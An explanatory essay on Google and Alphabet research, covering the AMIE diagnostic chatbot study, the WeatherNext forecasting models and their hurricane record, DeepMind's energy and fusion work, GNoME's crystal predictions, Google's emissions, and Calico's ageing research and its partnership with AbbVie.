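Google Research and Google DeepMind are developing AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In early studies with actors playing patients, it often did better than family doctors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tried it with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic in 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). This version ran on Gemini 2.5, with detailed instructions but no extra medical training.

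Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an appointment for a new complaint. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it for safety reasons, but never did. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors examined the records to decide what had been wrong with each of the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

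AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each case. The list included the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%), and the first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). Reviewers who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about the same as the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

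The doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without it. The suggestions might also have influenced some of the final diagnoses, since 52 of the 98 rested on a doctor's judgement without a confirming test. The patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental-health complaints.

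*The Lancet* published the study of AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, in October 2026. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), Alphabet paid for the research, and the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is optimistic for a study without a comparison group. The study is good evidence that AMIE can take a medical history safely under close supervision, but it can't show whether AMIE improves patients' health or is safe without a doctor watching.

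A randomised trial could answer more of these questions. In February 2026 Google announced one with Included Health, an American company that provides online medical appointments. The trial will compare AI with standard care for patients across the United States (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). It still needed ethical approval when Google announced it, and no results had appeared by early December. Google has also tested AMIE in video consultations, but only in simulations (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Google hasn't released AMIE for outsiders to run.

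### Free models and paid services

Google gives away MedGemma, a family of smaller medical models that developers can adapt. It published the first in 2025 and MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, the larger version of MedGemma 2 is for hospital servers and the smaller one runs on phones and laptops, even offline. Hospitals can download the weights and run the model themselves, so patients' records don't have to leave the hospital and Google can't switch it off as it did Streams.

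Google's terms for the original MedGemma allowed companies to build commercial products with it, but left them responsible for testing those products and getting any regulatory approval they needed. These terms were much closer to the open release of AlphaFold 2 than to the restrictions on AlphaFold 3.

Most of the evidence for MedGemma 2 still comes from tests on computers. The smaller version answered 82.3% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). Exam questions supply the relevant facts, which a doctor has to find by talking to and examining a patient, so the scores are weak evidence of how safe the model would be in a clinic.

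Google expects to earn money from medical AI through its cloud business. In November 2026 Google Cloud launched Gemini for healthcare, which retrieves patients' records, prepares paperwork and checks insurance details for hospitals and insurers. It was available only as a preview, according to *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026). Free models may help sell such services, because a developer who starts with MedGemma may later rent Google's computers or pay for Gemini. Hospitals already pay for administrative software, so Google can earn money from it without first proving that its AI improves patients' health.

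## Weather forecasting and energy research

DeepMind's weather researchers could download most of the data they needed, whereas its medical researchers needed hospitals to share patients' records. European governments had already paid for a detailed archive of the world's past weather, and Google DeepMind has trained a series of forecasting models on it. Anyone can now use several of these models for free, while the newest one supplies forecasts to Google's products and cloud customers.

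### Physics simulation and learned models

Weather services have long forecast by simulation. They first combine measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, a step called data assimilation. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for how air, heat and moisture move to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the date of the forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), supported by 35 countries, runs the simulation that meteorologists usually consider the best in the world.

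Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *GraphCast* that finer grid boxes and better equations improve a weather simulation, but a longer archive of past weather doesn't directly improve it. Developers of a learned model instead train a neural network on past weather until it can predict how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, without giving it any equations of physics. Training takes weeks, but each forecast then takes very little computation. GraphCast, DeepMind's first model of the whole globe, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. ECMWF's main simulation took about an hour on a supercomputer.

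### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast represents the weather at about a million points, which are 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers: five for conditions at the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six for conditions higher up, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels. A forecast goes through these steps:

1. The user supplies two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one from six hours earlier.
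2. The network condenses the million points into a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe.
3. It updates every mesh point 16 times using the points connected to it. Some connections join neighbours and others cross large parts of the globe, so distant weather systems can affect a local forecast within a few updates.
4. It converts the mesh back into the original grid and predicts how each number will change over the next six hours.
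5. It treats the result as the new current state and starts again. Ten days takes 40 rounds.

Each round therefore calculates

weather in 6 hours = weather now + change predicted from (weather now, weather 6 hours ago)

Small errors can grow because every round after the first starts from the previous round's prediction. The developers reduced these errors by training the network on chains of up to 12 rounds, or three days. Training on 39 years of weather data took about four weeks on 32 chips.

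Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them. Most of the combinations where it did worse were in the stratosphere, above nearly all the weather people experience. The test left out rain and snow because the archive's figures for them have known biases.

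GraphCast's developers also trained it to minimise squared error, which favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns and will miss the other. A forecast of 40 for one town and 0 for the other has an average squared error of 800. A forecast of 20 for both has an average squared error of only 400, although neither town will have winds of 20. GraphCast's forecasts for several days ahead are therefore blurred. HRES doesn't blur its forecasts like this, which puts it at a disadvantage when the two are compared on squared error. When Lam and colleagues blurred each system's forecasts by the best amount for that system, GraphCast was still more accurate in 88% of the comparisons. Blurring therefore doesn't explain GraphCast's lead, but it makes the forecasts less useful to anyone preparing for extreme winds.

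### Ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2

Forecasters deal with uncertainty by running many forecasts, called an ensemble, with slightly different starting conditions or assumptions. If a storm hits a city in 10 forecasts out of 50, they can estimate the risk at 20%. ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, has 50 forecasts, and running them on a supercomputer is expensive.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) introduced GenCast, which produces ensembles of forecasts with diffusion, the technique that AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms. GenCast starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. Different noise leads to a different forecast, and each forecast is sharp. A 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on one chip, and an ensemble's forecasts can run in parallel on many chips.

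A fair test of an ensemble has to reward both accuracy and honest uncertainty. Price and colleagues used a standard score, for which lower is better:

score = average distance of the forecasts from the outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C. Two forecasts of 18°C and 22°C score 1 (counting each forecast's distance from itself as zero), while two forecasts of 22°C score 2, which is worse. All four are wrong by two degrees, but the second pair showed no uncertainty. GenCast scored significantly better than ENS, ECMWF's ensemble forecast, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets for 2019. ECMWF has since halved the spacing of its grid, but GenCast kept its advantage in a later comparison for 2023 that used the data forecasters have in real time.

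Price and colleagues also estimated what better probabilities are worth to someone deciding whether to prepare for extreme weather. Preparation pays when

probability of the event > cost of preparing ÷ loss if unprepared

If relief supplies for a heatwave cost a twentieth of the harm they would prevent, a city should prepare whenever the risk is above 5%. In an example like this, the savings from using GenCast's one-day forecasts of extreme heat instead of historical averages were 1.9 times the savings from using ENS's. The figure applies to one kind of decision, and only if people act on the probabilities.

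Google brands these models WeatherNext and released WeatherNext 2 in November 2025. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explained the method in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. They trained four networks from different random starting settings, because the forecasts of such networks differ most where the training data leave the answer uncertain. For each forecast step, the program also draws 32 random numbers and uses them to adjust the whole network slightly. The same adjustment applies everywhere on the globe, which helps to keep distant parts of a forecast consistent. The network runs eight times as fast as GenCast because it needs only one pass per step, while GenCast needs many.

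Google reports in *WeatherNext 2* (2025) that the model beat its predecessor, Google's GenCast, on 99.9% of combinations of weather variable and lead time. This figure measures progress within Google, not how often WeatherNext 2 beats a physics simulation.

### The hurricane record

Hurricanes provide a better test, because forecasters publish their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares its own forecasts and the main computer models with each storm's actual path. In 2025 it used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) give the official results for that year in the centre's *Forecast Verification Report*:

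| 2025 season | Google DeepMind's track forecasts | Google DeepMind's intensity forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Slightly better than the NHC's from 12 to 72 hours ahead | The best of the models, and about level with the NHC at most times |
| Eastern Pacific | Better than the NHC's from 48 to 120 hours ahead | The best single model up to 48 hours, but behind specialised hurricane models after that |

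The comparison leaves out the season's first few storms, which came before Google's model was available. The gap between Google's model and the main American physics model was much larger. Slashdot's *Google's New Hurricane Model Was Breathtakingly Good This Season* quotes preliminary figures from Ars Technica that put the average error in Atlantic storms' positions five days ahead at 165 nautical miles for Google's model and 360 for the American one.

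Google did better still in 2026. By 6 September, its hurricane track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's five days ahead, across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, as Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

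These 2026 figures are preliminary, and the Atlantic sample is small. Isaias was the season's only Atlantic hurricane, compared with seven in an average year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The Pacific was much busier, so the result doesn't depend on one storm.

The people who measured the forecasts' accuracy also have links to Google. James Franklin, a former NHC official who compiled the 2026 figures, is a co-author of Google DeepMind's 2026 *Nature* paper on the model. So are Cangialosi, Martinez and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias. But the forecasts and the storms' paths are public, so anyone can check the calculations, and these people are among the best qualified to make them.

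Human forecasters are still needed even when Google's model beats the official forecast. They could look at Google's predictions before issuing their own, so some of the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) accuracy in both years may have come from Google. They also give up a little accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because a town can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's forecasts had the smallest average error but swung back and forth more than the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google's model also predicted the strength of Isaias less accurately than the NHC did. Meteorologists told Meszaros they were uneasy about relying on a model when they can't tell why it is right or wrong.

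Google DeepMind tested its cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates that extra day with about a decade of normal progress. It also credits the model with helping the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) to warn Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa in 2025. An extra day could save many lives, but nobody has published an estimate of how many people the model has saved, and the NHC would have issued warnings without it.

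### The public archive behind the models

GraphCast, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 all depend on ERA5, an archive that ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus programme. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather, hour by hour, that ECMWF made by feeding old measurements into a modern physics simulation. The simulation fills the gaps between weather stations and keeps the record consistent. Anyone may use the archive, including commercially, if they credit the source. ERA5 provided training data for the weather models, as the Protein Data Bank did for AlphaFold 2.

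WeatherNext 2 still depends on physics simulation after training, because it starts each forecast from an up-to-date picture of the atmosphere produced by ECMWF's data assimilation. The cyclone model also learned from a public database of nearly 5,000 past storms. Lam and colleagues acknowledged this dependence and wrote that their approach should not be seen as a replacement for traditional forecasting. If a government closed its weather service because Google's forecasts were better, those forecasts would soon get worse.

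WeatherNext 3, which Google launched in September 2026, relies somewhat less on simulations. It takes in satellite images directly, so it can produce a new forecast every hour, and its developers also trained it on weather-station readings and NASA's rainfall data. But it still uses a conventional analysis of the atmosphere alongside the images, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Public agencies also pay for most of the satellites and stations.

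ECMWF has built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF began running a single-forecast version as a daily public service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. AIFS has a design similar to GraphCast's, and ECMWF trained it on the same archive. ECMWF publishes the code and weights for anyone to use, including companies.

AIFS is the best available evidence of what would have happened without Google. For Isaias, its ensemble predicted the track better than any physics model but not as well as Google's. It has been much worse at predicting how strong hurricanes become. In the 2025 season its intensity forecasts were less accurate than guesses based on past storms, Local 10 reported. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction for the single-forecast version that cut its error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. ECMWF hadn't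 yet applied the correction to the ensemble, which forecasters use more.

Google therefore did lead public science, but perhaps by only a few years. Two other companies, NVIDIA and China's Huawei, published global models in 2022, as did an independent researcher, Ryan Keisler, whose design GraphCast's developers built on. Competition from companies probably encouraged ECMWF to move faster, and if so, some of the value of AIFS is a spillover from the companies' work.

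Public agencies have reused Google's models. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes how to adapt GraphCast to the Canadian weather service's data. In December 2025, the American weather service put into operation its first global AI models, which it built by retraining GraphCast on American data. American taxpayers therefore got a working system without paying for the original research.

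### What is free and what Google sells

Google initially released GraphCast's weights for non-commercial use only, according to Hugging Face's *DeepMind GraphCast*. It has since dropped that limit. In August 2026 it also released WeatherNext 2 and the cyclone model for any use. The current terms depend on what the user wants:

| What | Terms |
|---|---|
| Code and weights of GraphCast, GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and the cyclone model | Free for any use, with credit for the weights |
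| Forecasts for times at least an hour in the past | Free for any use, with credit |
| Live forecasts | Google's own terms for experimental data |
| WeatherNext 2 running on Google's computers | Google Cloud's terms, which forbid using it to build a competing product |
| WeatherNext 3 | Forecasts through Google products and Google Cloud; not on Google's list of open models |
| Satellite images and rainfall maps behind WeatherNext 3 | Openly shared |

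Google's terms of service ban competing products. The ban matters less than it seems to, because a company that wants to build a rival can download the open version of WeatherNext 2 and run it elsewhere.

Google released WeatherNext 2's weights nine months after launching the model, and only four weeks before WeatherNext 3 replaced it in Google's products. If this becomes a pattern, outsiders will have the weights of Google's previous model but not its newest, which will keep Google ahead. That restriction is much milder than the one on AlphaFold 3, whose weights companies still can't use.

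Weather research is also easier to justify to shareholders than most public-benefit science. Google uses WeatherNext 3 for the forecasts in Search, Maps and the Gemini app, and sells data to businesses such as wind-farm operators through its cloud services. Better forecasts may keep people using products that carry advertising. Google can't capture much of the value of a hurricane warning, but it would have reasons to pay for a good weather model even if no public agency used it.

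### Data-centre cooling, wind power and the British grid

DeepMind's energy research began in Google's data centres. Computers in a data centre turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and fans, pumps and chillers use more electricity to remove it. DeepMind trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict how changing the equipment's settings would affect energy use. In July 2016 it announced that following the networks' recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

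The saving in total electricity was much smaller. DeepMind also reported a fall of 15% in overhead, meaning all the electricity that doesn't go to the computers themselves. Google's data centres then had an average overhead of about 12% of what the computers used. For a typical site,

saving = (0.15 × 0.12) ÷ 1.12 = 1.6% of total electricity

That is still a lot of money for a company with Google's electricity bill. Google had already made its cooling unusually efficient, so buildings with less efficient cooling could gain more overall. In 2018, Google let the system adjust the equipment itself, under human supervision, and reported average savings of about 30% in cooling energy. In later trials of a related method at two commercial sites, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane saved about 9% and 13% of cooling energy.

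DeepMind's next energy project was in wind power. Power is worth more to an electricity grid when the supplier can promise a particular amount at a particular time. In 2019 DeepMind and Google described a neural network that used weather forecasts and turbine records to predict the output of 700 megawatts of American wind farms 36 hours ahead. It then recommended how much power to promise for each hour of the next day. The companies estimated that this raised the value of the wind power by about 20%, compared with making no promises. Suppliers could also have made some promises using an ordinary forecasting method, so the 20% isn't all due to AI. The turbines didn't generate more electricity, although higher earnings could encourage people to build more of them.

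In March 2017 Hassabis told the Financial Times that DeepMind was in early talks with National Grid, which then operated Britain's electricity system, about helping to run it. He suggested that AI might save 10% of the country's energy use without new infrastructure, but this figure was a hope rather than a test result. By March 2019 the talks had ended without a deal. Google could try out DeepMind's cooling software whenever it liked because it owned the data centres, whereas a grid operator would have needed to trust an outside supplier with a whole country's electricity supply.

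### Fusion

Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atoms, as the Sun does. A tokamak, the most common experimental design, uses magnets to hold a ring of extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from the walls of its chamber. The plasma is unstable, so a control system has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

DeepMind worked on this problem with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. Engineers normally design a separate controller for each aspect of the plasma. The researchers instead trained one neural network in a simulator, rewarding it when the plasma had the right shape, position and current. They then used it on the centre's tokamak, where it controlled 19 magnetic coils at once and produced several different plasma shapes. It also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at the same time. The results, published in *Nature* in 2022, showed that a controller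 trained in simulation can work on a real machine, but the experiments lasted only seconds and weren't meant to generate power.

In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The partners use TORAX, Google DeepMind's plasma simulator, to look for good operating settings before SPARC starts, and plan to develop AI controllers for it. Anyone can use TORAX for free. Google has a longer-running research partnership with another American company, TAE Technologies, which is developing a different type of reactor.

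Google has invested in both companies. It also agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth's first planned power station, so it would gain as an investor and as a customer if the research succeeded. Most of the benefit of cheap fusion power would still go to other people. No fusion company has yet sold electricity from a reactor, and AI control solves only one of the problems preventing it.

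### GNoME and the chemists' objections

New materials could improve batteries, solar cells and computer chips. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, which the company described as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. About 380,000 of them were the most stable, which made them the best candidates for making in a laboratory. Chemists had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

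GNoME generated possible crystals by changing known ones, and a neural network estimated the energy of each. A conventional physics calculation then checked the promising candidates, and the researchers used the results to retrain the network. A crystal counted as stable if

energy of the crystal − energy of the best mixture of other compounds with the same atoms ≤ 0

A crystal may fall apart if calculations show that its atoms could release energy by rearranging into other compounds. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals that GNoME predicted, which suggests that the calculations are often right.

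The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known materials. Thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out almost any practical use. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", arguing that a crystal becomes a material only when someone shows that it has a function.

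The calculations also assume perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but in many real compounds two similar metals share the same positions at random. A computer can list several ordered arrangements of those metals as separate discoveries, when a chemist who tried to make them would get one disordered compound that was already known. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues raised this objection to a related project, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that chose its targets partly with Google DeepMind's data. The laboratory had reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but the chemists concluded that it hadn't made any new ones.

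GNoME's list may still be useful for narrowing a search, and Google DeepMind published the 380,000 predicted structures, initially for non-commercial use. But the headline number was a count of predictions, many of them of little interest. AlphaFold 2 was tested against experimental structures that its developers hadn't seen. GNoME had no comparable test because a crystal has to be made before anyone can measure it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain, which could help by making and measuring more of the candidates.

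### Google's own emissions

Google often presents AI as a way to tackle climate change, but it uses a lot of electricity to run AI. Its electricity use rose 37% in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026). That increase was more than 20 times the 1.6% that the 2016 cooling system would have saved at a typical site. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and total emissions all reached record highs.

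Emissions from Google's own operations, including the electricity it buys, nevertheless fell by 2%. Together with the 37% rise in electricity use, that implies a fall of about 28% in operational emissions per unit of electricity:

0.98 ÷ 1.37 = 0.72

Google's operational emissions fell by 2%, mainly because it buys large amounts of clean power. In 2025 it signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy, according to Brandt (2026), Google's sustainability chief, in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. These purchases count against its emissions even when a data centre is drawing power from a gas-fired station. But emissions from its supply chain, which includes making its chips and building its data centres, rose by 25%, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* (2026).

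Google estimates that nine of its products helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times its own total. Subtracting one number from the other would be misleading because they are different kinds of quantity. Google can work out most of its own emissions from electricity bills and purchases, but to estimate the saving from a fuel-efficient route in Google Maps, it has to guess which route the driver would otherwise have taken. The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* notes that Google is still refining its method and that nobody has independently verified the data.

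Even a perfect estimate would not settle who deserves the credit. If a family with a Nest thermostat uses less gas, the family, its energy supplier and Google could all claim the same reduction. The products, which include thermostats, a tool for planning solar panels and software for timing traffic lights, also have little to do with the energy research described above. Google could keep offering them all while building fewer data centres for Gemini. Fusion hasn't avoided any emissions yet. The cooling system has, but those savings already appear in Google's electricity bills, so adding them to the 41 million tonnes would count them twice.

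## Calico and research on ageing

Google gives away the weights of its older weather models, but Calico, Alphabet's company for research on ageing, keeps much more of its work private. It shared much of the cost of developing drugs with the American drug company AbbVie from 2014 until AbbVie reportedly pulled out in November 2025. No drug from the partnership has reached the market yet.

### Levinson and the company's aims

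Google started Calico, short for California Life Sciences, in September 2013 with Arthur Levinson as chief executive. Levinson had run Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs by genetic engineering. He had been a Google director from 2004 to 2009, according to GEN's *Google-Backed Calico Joins AbbVie in Up-to-$1.5B Collaboration*. Calico soon hired Cynthia Kenyon, a biologist who had shown in 1993 that a mutation in a single gene can double the lifespan of a small worm. Her result gave scientists reason to hope that a drug might slow ageing too.

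Journalists described Calico's purpose in grander terms than the company did. Time magazine asked on its cover in 2013 whether Google could solve death, and Pharmaceutical Processing World later claimed in *Alphabet's Calico renews AbbVie partnership* that Calico had vowed to "cure death". Levinson's stated goal in 2014 was to develop "life-enhancing therapies for people with age-related diseases". Calico also wanted to understand the biology that controls lifespan.

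Calico can patent a drug, but it can capture little of the value of a discovery about why animals age. American regulators approve drugs for particular diseases and don't treat ageing as one, so a company that hopes to lengthen healthy life has to pick a disease for its trials.

### Reconciling the AbbVie sums

AbbVie and Calico announced their partnership in September 2014 and extended it twice. Calico was to do the early research and run trials up to Phase 2a, the stage at which small studies look for the first signs that a drug works. AbbVie could then take over a promising drug, run the larger trials and sell it. The table combines the terms from Calico (2014), Calico (2018) and AbbVie (2021).

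| Agreement | New money from each partner | Calico leads early research until | Calico runs trials up to Phase 2a until |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Up to $250 million, and possibly $500 million more | 2019 | 2024 |
| June 2018 | $500 million | 2022 | 2027 |
| July 2021 | $500 million | 2025 | 2030 |

News reports variously value the partnership at $1.5 billion, $1.75 billion and $3.5 billion. The first figure is the most that both companies together could have paid under the 2014 agreement. With the two extensions, the maximum for each partner was

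250 + 500 + 500 + 500 = $1,750 million

and twice that is $3.5 billion, the figure in pharmaphorum's *AbbVie exits alliance with Alphabet biotech Calico*.

A table in AbbVie's *2024 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) matches this sum, listing a Calico expense of $1,750 million for 2013 to 2022 and nothing for 2023 or 2024. Companies often record an expense before they pay it. AbbVie recorded the last $500 million in 2021 but agreed to pay it in two equal instalments beginning in 2023, according to its *2021 Form 10-K*. It had therefore paid at most $1.25 billion by the end of 2022, although several news outlets took the table to mean that it had spent all the money by then. The full $1.75 billion was only about 3% of AbbVie's research spending from 2013 to 2022, by the company's own adjusted measure.

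Calico's half presumably came from Alphabet, since Calico had no products to sell. Google said in its 2014 annual report that it had put $240 million into Calico and promised up to $490 million more. Cross-subsidy therefore paid for roughly half of the partnership, as well as any work Calico did on its own.

AbbVie's money also gave Calico a reason to be secretive. AbbVie was paying for an option to take an exclusive licence, and that option would have been worth less if competitors had known which proteins Calico was trying to block.

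### Naked mole-rats and family trees

Calico has still published a good deal of basic research. Its best-known paper, from 2018, is about naked mole-rats, which are nearly hairless African rodents about the size of a mouse. In most mammals the risk of dying rises steeply with age. For human adults it doubles about every eight years, a pattern known as Gompertz's law:

risk at age t = risk at age 30 × 2^((t − 30) ÷ 8)

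By this formula a 70-year-old is 32 times as likely to die within a year as a 30-year-old.

Graham Ruby, Megan Smith and Rochelle Buffenstein of Calico examined records that Buffenstein had collected over three decades on more than 3,000 naked mole-rats. Once the animals were six months old, their risk of dying was about 1 in 10,000 per day, and it didn't rise as they got older. At that rate, half the adults would still be alive after about 19 years. A rodent of this size would normally live for about six years.

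Other biologists, led by Philip Dammann, replied in 2019 that it was premature to call the naked mole-rat a non-ageing mammal because the records included too few very old animals. The Calico group repeated the analysis about five years after the first paper, with twice as much data, and found the same pattern. The study doesn't explain what causes this pattern, so it's a starting point for other research rather than something Calico could sell.

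Another 2018 study used family trees from the genealogy company Ancestry, covering more than 400 million people. Calico and Ancestry estimated that inherited genes account for less than 10% of the variation in human lifespan, compared with 15% to 30% in earlier estimates. They found that even in-laws tend to have similar lifespans, probably because people marry partners who resemble them in wealth, habits and other things that affect health. Earlier estimates had wrongly included part of this similarity in the effect of genes. Calico published the finding, which is useful to anyone considering a search for longevity genes.

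### The complaint about secrecy

Many researchers nevertheless thought Calico shared too little. In 2017 Nir Barzilai, who studies ageing at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, told The New Yorker that nobody outside the company knew what Calico was doing and that it didn't seem to be tackling the problem. Felipe Sierra, who then directed research on the biology of ageing at the US National Institutes of Health, told Vox that he wanted to know more so that public researchers could collaborate with Calico or work on other things.

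David Botstein, then Calico's chief scientific officer, gave the company's fullest reply in 2016. He told MIT Technology Review that in the best case Calico would have something profound to offer in ten years, and that until then it would have only small scientific advances to talk about. Calico has since described the AbbVie partnership as an "open runway" on which scientists could try things, fail and start again.

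Botstein's answer is a good reason not to give interviews about unfinished work, but it doesn't deal with Sierra's concern. Calico was reportedly following about a thousand mice from birth to death to look for early signs of ageing. Another laboratory could waste years and a lot of money on a similar experiment without knowing about Calico's. Calico needed to keep its drug molecules secret until it had applied for patents, but describing the mouse study would probably have done it little harm.

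Calico has been more open about its results than its plans. In 2023, for example, scientists at Calico and AbbVie and their academic colleagues published a detailed account in *Nature* of one of the partnership's cancer drugs. The drug blocks two enzymes that restrain immune cells, so the cells attack tumours more strongly.

### How fosigotifator works

Calico's most advanced brain drug, fosigotifator, began with research at a public university. Carmela Sidrauski, Peter Walter and their colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco found a molecule called ISRIB that stops cells from shutting down protein production under stress. Calico licensed the technology in 2015, and Sidrauski joined the company.

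A cell starts making each protein with the help of a molecule called eIF2, which delivers the first amino acid. After each delivery, a larger molecule called eIF2B has to recharge eIF2. When a cell is under stress, perhaps from a virus or clumps of damaged protein, it attaches a phosphate group to some of its eIF2. The altered eIF2 sticks to eIF2B and blocks it. The cell then makes less of most proteins and more of a few that help it cope.

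This reaction, the integrated stress response, protects cells for a short time. If it lasts too long, nerve cells may run short of proteins they need. Fosigotifator attaches to eIF2B and helps keep it active, so the cell can go on making proteins.

### The ALS trial

Calico and AbbVie tested the drug in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. A protein called TDP-43 forms clumps in these cells, and the clumps may set off the stress response. The drug was one of seven to join the HEALEY trial by January 2025. HEALEY, run from Massachusetts General Hospital, tests several ALS drugs at once under common rules, so companies don't each have to set up their own trial.

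The researchers randomly assigned patients to a main dose of fosigotifator, a higher exploratory dose or a placebo. The main measure combined survival with patients' ability to do everyday things such as walking, speaking and swallowing. Calico (2025) announced in January that neither dose had significantly slowed the disease after 24 weeks. The main dose also made no significant difference to breathing or quality of life. Side effects were similar in all groups.

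Patients on the higher dose did seem to lose strength in their arms and legs more slowly, and their breathing may have declined more slowly too. Such results are common when a trial measures many things. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The strength result could justify another trial of the higher dose, but it doesn't show that the drug works. A drug from Denali Therapeutics that also acts on eIF2B failed in the same trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*. The two failures suggest that the problem is targeting eIF2B to treat ALS, and not just Calico's molecule.

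### Vanishing white matter disease

Fosigotifator has a better chance in vanishing white matter disease than in ALS. This very rare inherited disorder destroys the brain's white matter, the tissue that connects its regions. It is caused by mutations that weaken eIF2B, the molecule that the drug activates, whereas the stress response is one of many suspected causes of damage in ALS. In animals with such mutations, the drug improved movement and lengthened life.

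On 23 June 2026 Calico (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the drug "breakthrough therapy" status for this disease, which has no approved treatment. The FDA gives this status when early evidence from patients suggests a substantial improvement on existing treatments, and it then works more closely with the company. The status is not an approval, and Calico is still running an early trial in adults, children and infants. Calico gave no figures for how much the patients had improved.

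Symptoms of the disease often begin between the ages of two and six. Success would matter a great deal to affected families, but it wouldn't show that Calico can slow ageing. Calico argues, however, that the stress response also plays a part in ageing.

### AbbVie leaves

On 12 November 2025 the health news site STAT, citing internal emails, reported that AbbVie was ending its partnership with Calico. About 100 AbbVie chemists were to lose their jobs, according to BioSpace's *AbbVie Ends 11-Year Relationship With Calico, Lays Off 100+*. AbbVie planned to move the money from small-molecule drugs, which chemists make and patients often take as pills, to antibodies and cell and genetic therapies.

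AbbVie didn't comment publicly, but Calico effectively confirmed the report. It thanked AbbVie and said the partnership had brought five drugs into human trials and had more than 20 projects at an earlier stage.

The early-research part of the agreement was due to end in 2025 anyway, so AbbVie may simply have decided against a third extension. The ALS failure probably made an extension less likely, although the reason given in the emails was the change of strategy. Calico's work had suited AbbVie for eleven years, and it stopped doing so at least partly because of AbbVie's other plans. A partner can withdraw its money for such reasons even when the research is going well.

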